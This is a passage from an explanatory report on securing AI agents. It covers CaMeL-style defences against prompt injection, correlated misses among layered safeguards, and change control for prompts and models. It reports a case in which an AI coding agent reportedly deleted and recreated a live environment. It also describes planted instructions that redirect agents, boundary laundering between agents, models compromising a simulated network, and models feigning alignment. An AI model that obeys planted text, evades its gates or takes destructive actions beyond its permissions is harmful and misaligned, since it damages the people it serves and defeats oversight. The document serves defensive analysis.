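An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. At the second line it calls the quarantined model, which reads the letter but has no tools. The quarantined model returns a number, which the interpreter stores as `rent`. The privileged model has already finished the plan, so nothing in the letter can add a step to it.

This protects the sequence of actions, but an attacker may also want to change the values inside it. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels, so `amount` carries the label of the landlord's letter. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

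Suppose the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the claimant's file to a stranger. The instruction may completely compromise the quarantined model, but the model can only return a number, and the plan contains no email step. If the letter instead gives a false rent, the plan runs normally with the wrong figure. A policy could block any payment whose amount depends on a landlord's letter, but it would also block payments to honest tenants.

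### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original evaluation, CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while keeping task performance comparable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in that evaluation. The benchmark counted one as a success only because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following a document that the attacker had changed.

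Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use, so fixing the plan in advance should be enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 tested the labels and policies.

With the policy checks off, a few attacks succeeded. Two of them used a task that asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a plan that could call tools to carry out whatever instructions the file contained, so the untrusted text again controlled what the agent did. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 attempts at the ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the checks off. The benchmark's bank customers often ask the agent to act on a document's contents, which a strict policy forbids.

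Their own system, Randori, lets the planning model explicitly mark an untrusted value as acceptable for a specific use. Randori completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the agent had been told to follow a file's payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. A label records where a value came from, but cannot show whether it is true. The benefits agency has the same problem with a forged letter, and needs an independent source, such as a tenancy register, to verify the rent.

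CaMeL also takes more computing than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). CaMeL needed the most computing of any defence in that comparison. *ToolFence* (2026) also found it much slower than lighter defences, and attributes this to the number of stages: writing the program, interpreting it, rewriting it after errors, and calling the quarantined model for each untrusted document.

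Later work has found gaps in the labels too. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch of a program that runs. If a program changes a variable only when the claimant's balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but its label still marks it as public. CaMeL also retries failed plans from outside the part of the system that tracks labels, and each refusal can leak a little about the data that led to it.

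Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that a CaMeL policy examines one tool call at a time, while the plan is already running. If the agency requires a caseworker's approval before a large payment, CaMeL may do all the work on a claim before discovering that the plan has no approval step. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of possible states and checks every path through it before any tool runs. One of its rules for payments is:

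AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "on every path, at every step", and a tainted value is one that depends on untrusted data. The rule therefore forbids any plan that could send money if an outsider could have influenced the recipient or the amount. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times.

### Boundaries between agents

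CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but the benefits agency now has two models that pass information to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested a coordinating agent that could call a database agent and a messaging agent. CaMeL protected each of them separately. The user asked for a Slack message to a colleague summarising some job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address, and the messaging agent followed it.

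The database agent and the coordinator had both handled the planted text correctly, as data. But the coordinator then put its summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. An agent protected by CaMeL trusts its user's request, and here the coordinator was the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that when agents call other agents as tools, if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results along, some request will let that data alter what the system does.

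Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. At the benefits agency, the reader should return the rent as a number and the tenancy date as a date. The landlord's name has to be free text, so it should be passed as a sealed value that the proposer can attach to a record but not read.

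Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5, so this benchmark can no longer measure how much protection CaMeL adds for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to other attacks, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model.

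The researchers measured the loss of usefulness on a second benchmark, made up of industrial maintenance tasks. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. No policies were switched on in these runs, so the figures mostly reflect the effect of planning in advance. Agents often found partway through a task that they needed another step, which their plan did not allow for. In other cases, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones, and the plan continued unchanged.

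### Eleven attacks and the problem of unknown tasks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin, and records which security principles each violated. Many violated more than one.

| Principle | Meaning | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | sensitive data does not reach untrusted places | 11 |
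| Least privilege | each component has only the access its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | a monitor checks every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | attackers cannot alter the trusted parts of the system | 2 |
| Human weak link | the design allows for people's mistakes | 2 |

The researchers chose the cases, so the counts do not show how common each failure is. The figure for least privilege may also be too low, because the researchers attribute one attack on ChatGPT's memory feature to excessive access in their discussion but not in their tally. Even so, the top row supports the case for labels. An agent often needs both sensitive data and an outside connection to do its job, and the harm comes from letting the data out through that connection.

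Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's task depends on what the user asks for. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent should now lose its permission to write, but it has already read the page, which may contain planted text. Clearing the agent's memory is safe but discards useful work, and keeping it means setting new permissions while untrusted text is in the model's context.

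If a model sets the permissions for each request, the boundary again depends on a model's judgement. Engineers cannot easily write the rules by hand either, because a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive in each case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliably translating such rules into enforceable ones as an open research problem.

The benefits agency largely avoids this difficulty because it processes the same kind of claim thousands of times and can write the permissions once. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* explains that an agent that chooses its own steps, tools and sources is more useful but also gives attackers more to target. An organisation that gives an agent access to payments or power supplies should therefore give it a narrow, repetitive job where possible, because a general office assistant with the same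 access would be much harder to confine.

### When models can find the gaps

The obvious objection to compartmentalisation is that a sufficiently capable model will find a way around any boundary. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supports this objection. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network did so only in April.

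The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be a harder target. But the models found routes that Zero Energy's builders had not designed into it, and those builders knew their network better than an ordinary agency knows its own.

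*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers the objection by arguing that containment failed in the Hugging Face incident because nobody had applied the principles to the shared package service, and that the incident therefore does not discredit containment. This is a fair account of that incident, but the same argument could be made after any escape, so it cannot show that anyone can build a boundary that holds. The paper concedes that building one is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

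Engineers should plan for undiscovered gaps in the boundaries between compartments. They should test the boundaries continuously, because a check in January does not show what the network permits in April. They should also use capable models for the testing, as Anthropic now does, because a script finds only the faults its writer thought of.

It also helps to keep dangerous authority out of a model's reach instead of guarding it. If the payer's bank key sits in the reader's sandbox behind a permission check, a model that defeats the check can make payments. If the key exists only on a separate machine that accepts a claim number and an amount, a model that escapes the sandbox still has to break into that machine to get the key. None of the agency's three components needs to delete the claims database or change a claimant's bank account, so none should hold a credential that allows either.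 Some software does have to be able to make payments, and the agency should keep it small enough for a person to read in full.

Compartments do little to contain a mistake that every copy of a model makes, because each copy makes it inside its own properly sealed compartment, using a valid ten-minute token.

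## Layered safeguards and whether they fail independently

If every copy of a benefits agency's AI model mistakes a weekly wage for a monthly one and proposes overpayments, only a check that works differently from the model will stop them. The agency could require each proposed payment to pass three checks before it is made: a set of fixed rules, an AI judge (a second model that assesses the payment) and approval by a caseworker. This is defence in depth, and its value depends on how often all three checks miss the same incorrect payment.

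### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose gate i misses a share mᵢ of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, the whole stack misses

M = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

With three gates that each miss 10%, M is 0.1%. Out of 1,000 harmful payments, the rules let through 100, the judge lets through 10 of those, and the caseworker approves one. The argument is attractive because none of the gates has to be especially good. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. One safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, while ten that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If all ten fail in exactly the same conditions, the risk is 10%, and the single technique would have been the better choice.

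The doubtful step is the one from 100 payments to 10. Those 100 have already got past the rules, and whatever hid them from the rules may hide them from the judge too. For two gates the exact formula is

M = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the gates miss exactly the same actions. With two 10% gates, a φ of 0.4 raises M from 1% to 4.6%.

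Two gates' misses can be correlated even if the gates share nothing except the work they check. Suppose one harmful payment in ten is hard to spot, and each gate misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones. Each gate then misses 10% overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 1%. Instead, both miss 30% of the hard payments and 0.25% of the easy ones, or 3.25% of the total. Eckhardt and Lee worked out this effect for software in 1985, where separately written programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone (recounted in Ghanem, 2026, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*).

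Correlation can also come from a common-cause failure. The nuclear industry led the work on these, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first modelling guideline to an American reactor safety study of 1975. A standard shortcut is the beta factor, β. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, it is the share of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes. Applied to n gates with the same miss rate m, it gives roughly

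M ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ

If a common cause lies behind only a tenth of each gate's misses, M for the same three 10% gates is 1.07%, ten times the independent figure. A fourth gate lowers it to 1.01%, but no number of extra gates would bring it below 1%, because the βm term does not shrink as gates are added. At the benefits agency, a common cause might be a forged letter that both models read, an income feed containing last year's figures, or one configuration file that can switch off every gate.

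### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers once hoped to make software failures independent by having separate people write the same program. In N-version programming, several versions run side by side and the majority answer wins. Related designs were already in use by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed, and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red in the same situation. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

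Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be included in the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

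Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. When the researchers asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

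Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 48 programs that qualified were written in three languages with five agent products. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs, across languages and products, made the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

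Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419. Voting corrects a mistake made by only one of the three programs, but not one that two of them share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of redundancy is lost when programs do not fail independently. Across 224 programming problems and twelve models, voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent. The share fell below 30% when the same model wrote all five programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

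### Rules and AI judges on 1,119 actions

A gate that checks an agent's actions can stop an action alone, unlike a program that votes on an answer. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often such gates fail together. Yang tested one rule layer and four AI judges on 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of them labelled "block". The rule layer checks the text of an action against 174 search patterns. The judges were GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, though part of the Opus run used a different version from the one Yang had requested. Each judge read the proposed action, rated its risks and gave a verdict.

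The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3% (7 actions) that both did miss. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so if the two judges' misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2% (29 actions). Of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, the rule layer caught 52 and Haiku caught 30.

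To compare stacks, Yang converts the joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln M / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the gates' individual miss rates, which for two gates is √(m₁m₂). For the two judges, g is 0.105, so n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, which means the second judge added about a third of a layer. For the rules and Opus, n is 2.06. It is above two because the pair missed slightly fewer actions together than would be expected if their misses were independent.

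The measure can be misleading when two gates have different miss rates. If the gates overlap completely, n equals 1 only when their miss rates are equal, and the lowest possible n rises as the rates move further apart. Yang also tried a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of harmful actions. Pairing it with any judge would give an n of at least 1.83, even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed.

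A judge could also answer "review", which sends the action to a person. The figures so far count that as a catch. Yang reports both ways of counting:

| Stack | Missed, if review counts as a catch | Missed, if review counts as a miss | n, if review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 32 | 1.46 |
| Four judges | 5 | 19 | 1.65 |
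| Rules and four judges | 2 | 2 | 2.77 |

On the stricter count, five independent layers with these miss rates would let through about one harmful action in 26,000. The real stack let through two of 560, roughly 90 times that rate. Two misses are too few for a precise ratio, but an agency that multiplied the five rates would badly overestimate its protection.

Using a judge from another company did not help much. Yang later tested a DeepSeek model, and its pairings with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34 on the stricter count, about the same as a pair of Claude judges.

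A gate's own accuracy was also a poor predictor of how much it added to the others. On the stricter count, the three Claude judges all missed the same 32 harmful actions. The rule layer caught 28 of them, and GPT-5.5 caught 13. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The crude blocklist had an 86% miss rate, but it caught two or three of the actions that each group had missed.

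These results are seriously limited because people and language models wrote the test cases, and nobody adapted attacks to the gates. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write a harmful command that matches none of them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested the filters around a chatbot against an adaptive attacker and found that measuring layers one at a time understated how much got through the whole stack.

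The rule layer also did well mainly on cases its developers had already seen. They had tuned it on one of the three collections of cases and patched it after seeing another, and it missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of those two. On the third collection, which covered cloud, identity and software-release systems, it missed 52.9%. At that rate, even a fully independent rule layer paired with a judge that misses 10.5% would leave a joint miss rate of 5.6%, no better than the two overlapping judges.

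Yang found no correlation between rules and judges in the data, but does not conclude that they are independent. For three of the four pairings of rules and judge, the sample was too small to establish independence even if the two had been perfectly independent. On another research team's set of risky shell commands, where every gate missed most cases, the rule-and-judge pairs fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. The finding that two AI judges overlap heavily is much firmer, since it held for every pair and in repeat runs with other model versions.

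### Safeguards with a common origin

Yang could not establish why the judges missed the same actions. Shared difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on how Yang measured it. The rest might come from something the models have in common, such as their training.

Dung and Mai raise the possibility that the techniques developers use to align models could fail together. They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Three of the techniques fit easily into current practice: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. By their analysis, these three share almost all their failure conditions. They all adjust a model that has already learned most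 of its abilities, and they all rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce.

Other techniques look more complementary. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. This might expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering reads and alters a model's internal activity, so collusion between models does not affect it. But a model that became deceptive early in training might learn to fool it. However, six of the seven techniques depend on the model generalising safely from its alignment training, and Kutasov and colleagues found this generalisation to be unreliable.

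Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by argument and call their analysis exploratory. It identifies conditions under which a technique could fail, but not how likely those conditions are. Two techniques with the same weakness also don't necessarily fail on the same occasion. Still, the analysis gives an operator a reason to distrust a judge trained in the same way as the agent.

Ghanem makes a related argument about software security. One family of models may now write a program, defend it and attack it in tests, and a flaw that the model tends to write may also be one that it tends to overlook. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing a reviewer's misses on the author's flaws with its misses on flaws from elsewhere:

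ρ = share of programs with a flaw that passes review / (share of programs with a flaw × share of planted flaws that the reviewer misses)

Suppose a model leaves a flaw in 10% of its programs, and a reviewing model misses 20% of the flaws that someone else planted. If the two failures were independent, 2% of the programs would go out with an undetected flaw. If the reviewer misses half of the first model's own flaws, the actual rate is 5%, and ρ, the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected under independence, is 2.5.

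Nobody has measured ρ across all three roles, and Ghanem presents the claim that they fail together as a hypothesis. The coding experiments support it for pairs of programs. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that continues, more capable models could be worse at catching each other's errors. However, fully automated systems in a 2025 US government contest found 54 of 63 planted flaws without human help, and conventional tools, such as a test that detects crashes, do not share a language model's blind spots.

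A wrong standard can also make all the layers fail together. If the benefits agency writes down the wrong income threshold, the proposer, the rules and the judge will all apply it.

### When an escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. The other gates did so between 2 and 17 times. Yang found that five conclusions reversed when a review no longer counted as a catch, and each time the original count had flattered GPT-5.5 or its pairings:

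| Measure | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, easily the lowest | 9.8%, close to Opus |
| Correlation of its misses with the other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Harmful actions it adds to the three Claude judges' catches | 21 | 13 |
| n when paired with each Claude judge | 1.40, 1.40 and 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34 and 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

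The reason is easiest to see in an extreme case. A judge that answered "review" to everything would have a miss rate of zero on the generous count, although it had done nothing except hand the whole job to somebody else. Whether that protects anyone depends on the somebody else. If a judge lets through a share a of harmful actions outright and escalates a share e, and the reviewer wrongly approves a share h of those, then

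effective miss rate = a + h × e

For GPT-5.5, the rate is 1.4% + h × 8.4%, where h is the share of harmful actions reaching the human reviewer that the reviewer approves. The rate is 1.4% if the reviewer approves none of them, 4.8% if the reviewer approves 40%, and 9.8% if the reviewer approves them all. Yang's study had no human reviewers, so it gives no value for h.

### Human approval as a layer

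A caseworker seems well suited to be an extra gate, because people learn differently from models and so should make different mistakes. Ghanem thinks they probably do, but warns that this difference is easy to lose. A caseworker who first reads that the AI judge rated a payment safe may accept that rating. The two gates then miss the same payments, and the second adds delay but little protection.

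The evidence Ghanem assembles is discouraging. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people who supervise a usually reliable machine gradually stop checking it properly. Both experts and novices did this, and training did not stop them. In a controlled study by Perry and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

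Volume makes this worse, because false alarms add up as gates are added. If n gates each stop a share f of legitimate actions, and any one of them can stop an action, the stack stops

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

when the false alarms are independent. Suppose the benefits agency has three automatic gates that each wrongly flag 4% of payments. F is 11.5%, so in a round of 50,000 payments about 5,760 legitimate ones go to the caseworkers. At five minutes each, that is 480 hours of work. A team of four with one 35-hour week to do it would have less than a minute and a half per payment. If 50 harmful payments are in the same queue, more than 99% of the items a caseworker opens will be fine, and approving without reading will nearly always be right.

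The agency needs to know the agent's error rate before it can use the approval rate to judge whether caseworkers are checking, since they should approve nearly everything if the agent is good. If an audit finds that 2% of proposals are wrong and the caseworkers reject only 0.5%, they are catching at best a quarter of the errors. The agency can measure the share of errors they catch directly by planting wrong payments in the queue, with the payer set to refuse them, and counting how many the caseworkers stop. The planted errors also give caseworkers a reason to stay alert. Parasuraman and Manzey found that vigilance recovered when the machine's reliability varied.

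Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on a machine when they had to form their own judgement before seeing its answer. The agency could therefore hide the AI judge's verdict until the caseworker has recorded their own. This takes extra time on every case, so it suits a short queue. If only payments above £2,000 need approval and there are 500 of them in a round, the same four caseworkers have nearly 17 minutes for each. They can check a random sample of the smaller payments afterwards. Ghanem predicts that such sampling, within strict limits on what the machine may do, will catch more errors than rushed approval of everything. This has not been tested directly, and sampling afterwards makes sense only for payments that the agency can recover.

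### The case against more layers

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can contribute to disasters because each one adds parts that interact in ways nobody foresaw. Engineers accept much of this. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which reduces one hazard but requires designers to work out what happens if it fails. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, redundancy can make a system less reliable because there are more components to break.

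Each added gate is another component that can fail. If a benefits agency's gates refuse everything when they are down, an outage in any one of them stops rent payments. If each gate is down 0.1% of the time, one gate stops payments for about 9 hours a year and three stop them for about 26, or less if their outages overlap. An AI judge also gives attackers another target, because it reads text they may have written.

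False confidence may be the greater danger. Suppose the agency has one judge that misses 5% of harmful payments. It adds a second and multiplies their miss rates to estimate how many payments will get past both. Reassured by the result, it loosens the settings to reduce false alarms, and each judge now misses 10.5%. By the same multiplication, the agency expects both to miss only 1.1%. If their misses overlap as much as Haiku's and Opus's did, both will miss 5.2%, slightly more than the original judge missed alone. The mail-order programs of the 1980s rested on the same mistake. People can also make it without arithmetic, by assuming that another gate will catch whatever they let through. Srinivasan and colleagues saw a similar diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents.

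This is a strong argument against adding a gate that resembles the existing ones, which brings all the drawbacks of another gate and little of the benefit, but a much weaker argument against adding a simple gate of a different kind. In Yang's data, the rules and one judge missed 7 harmful actions, while three Claude judges together missed at least 26, so the smaller stack performed better, at least on actions that the rules covered.

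Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar approach from their experience of aircraft and nuclear plants. If engineers cannot establish that a component is reliable, they add a guard that checks the component while it runs and is simple enough for them to be confident in. For example, a nuclear plant's protection system keeps pressure, temperature and flow inside fixed limits, which doesn't require detailed information about the core. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI companies' safety plans instead rely on adjusting the model, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

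Such a guard works only where somebody can write down which actions are safe. A maximum payment is easy to specify, but a fair decision on a disputed tenancy is not, so simple guards cannot replace judges and caseworkers everywhere. A sensible stack for the benefits agency might have four parts: fixed limits in the payer, a check of the claimed rent against a tenancy register, one AI judge for whatever the rules cannot express, and a caseworker for large payments. A second AI judge would be worth adding only if it caught planted errors that the other four parts missed.

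The agency should test all the gates together, using testers who know how each one works and are free to adapt. An escalation should count as a catch only if the caseworker then refuses the payment. The agency should repeat the test whenever a model or a rule changes, because the gates' failures may then overlap differently.

Testing can support only modest claims about how rarely the stack fails. If it stops all of 300 planted harmful payments, the agency can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of payments like those. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 payments without a miss. Ten independent safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful payments would together miss one in ten billion, but confirming that rate would take about 30 billion tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,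 concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

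## Change control and the audit record

The benefits agency can retest its gates after a change only if it knows about the change. Change control requires people to record and approve every change to a live system, and to be able to trace and reverse it. In ordinary software, most changes are edits to code, which engineers keep in a repository, a shared store that records who changed each line and when. But an AI agent's behaviour can change without any edit to the code.

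### Seven things that can change

| What changes | How it can happen | Why ordinary change control can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learned in training | the agency retrains a model that it hosts itself | engineers often keep these very large files outside the repository |
| The provider's model version | the provider answers a request with a different model | nobody at the agency does anything |
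| System prompt, the agent's standing instructions | someone edits the text on an administration page | the edit never passes through the repository |
| Tools | an outside supplier rewords a tool's description or alters what it does | the supplier's code is not in the agency's repository |
| Permissions | an administrator widens a role | access settings usually have their own screens and owners |
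| Retrieved data | staff load a new table of income thresholds | reviewers check the code that reads the table, not the table |
| Stored memory | the agent saves a note and reads it the next day | the agent makes the change itself in the course of its work |

Retrieved data and memory change all day, so nobody can approve each change beforehand. The agency can instead restrict who may write to them and keep dated copies. Memory needs particular care. If the agent saves a note that a certain landlord's letters are always accurate, the note will affect every later claim from that landlord's tenants, and no engineer will have seen it.

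### A model nobody requested

In Yang's October 2026 study of gates, the model version changed without any change on the researcher's end. Yang sent the 1,119 test actions to the Claude Opus judge in 112 batches and requested Claude Opus 5 each time, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the batches. Twelve of those 50 followed a refusal, and two showed a sequence of versions in the transcript. In the other 36, the only sign of the switch was a field attached to each reply that names the model that produced it.

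The older model also judged 68% of the actions involving cloud, identity and software-release systems, but only 30% of those in the rule layer's own benchmark, so anyone comparing Opus's results across the collections would have been partly comparing two models. Yang had planned to keep only the majority version's batches, but that would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions. The main results therefore use every batch, and a separate analysis splits them by version.

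Different versions of a model can behave very differently. Yang's Sonnet judge missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5, with referrals to a person counted as catches. In a later run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, but it wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. An agency that moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 without noticing would let many more harmful payments through, while a move the other way would fill its caseworkers' queue with false alarms.

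Fixing the model version does not guarantee the same results. An earlier run recorded as the same Sonnet 4.6 had flagged only 6 harmless actions, under different test conditions. The harness can also change the input. During one of Yang's runs, it silently gave the judges an index of nine notes from the project's memory, some of which named the software under test. Yang had to withdraw a statement that the judges saw no mention of the study. The extra text changed a few verdicts but none of the main results.

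Yang also requested "deepseek-chat" from DeepSeek, and a model called deepseek-v4-flash answered all 1,638 requests. The requested name is an alias, a label that a provider can point at a new model at any time. The benefits agency should request an exact version where the provider offers one. Its harness should also compare the model name in every reply with the approved name, and stop proposing payments if they differ.

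### One change from proposal to review

Suppose an engineer wants to stop the agent from mistaking weekly wages for monthly ones. She drafts one sentence for the system prompt, telling the model to identify the pay period before it calculates anything. Her proposal gives the old and new text, the reason for the change, the effect she expects and the release to return to if the change goes wrong.

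Automated tests then run the old and new prompts on 2,000 past claims for which caseworkers have established the correct outcome. The tests run each claim several times because the model can give different answers to the same input. The new prompt corrects 31 claims and breaks nine. A single accuracy score would show only the net gain of 22, so the tests also list every claim whose outcome changed.

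A colleague who had no part in writing the change reads that list. He sees that six of the nine broken claims come from people who are paid every four weeks, which the new sentence does not mention. He rejects the change, the engineer rewrites the sentence, and the tests run again. The repository has to enforce independent review by blocking approvals from the author's account.

After approval, a build service writes a manifest, a file that lists the exact model version and a fingerprint of the prompt, the tool definitions, the permissions and the gates' rules. It signs the manifest with a private key that neither engineer can read. The harness holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If anyone edits the prompt on the live server, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed manifest, and the harness refuses to run.

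The deployment itself logs the time, the manifest and the approver's name. The new version handles a small share of claims at first, then the rest. Two weeks later, the team checks whether wage errors fell as the engineer predicted, and whether the live system still matches its manifest.

### Edits that escaped review

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began giving political answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to The Decoder, xAI published an explanation on 16 May, attributing the answers to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. According to the company's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes.

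xAI restored the earlier prompt. It promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It had given a similar explanation three months before. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts, Grok had briefly censored some sources in February, and xAI blamed that on an unauthorised change too. A review process that an employee can bypass is only a request to employees. If the live system loads nothing without a valid signature, the same employee would also have to obtain the signing key or alter the software that checks it.

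The company also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and inviting comments on every change. Outsiders can now object to a prompt, but they cannot tell from the published file whether the live system uses the same text. To verify that, they would need something like the signed manifest and an independent party to check the running system against it.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. Amazon disputes the newspaper's account. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, also cites employees who said that Amazon's AI tools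 had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers did not have to get a second person's approval, which they would normally need.

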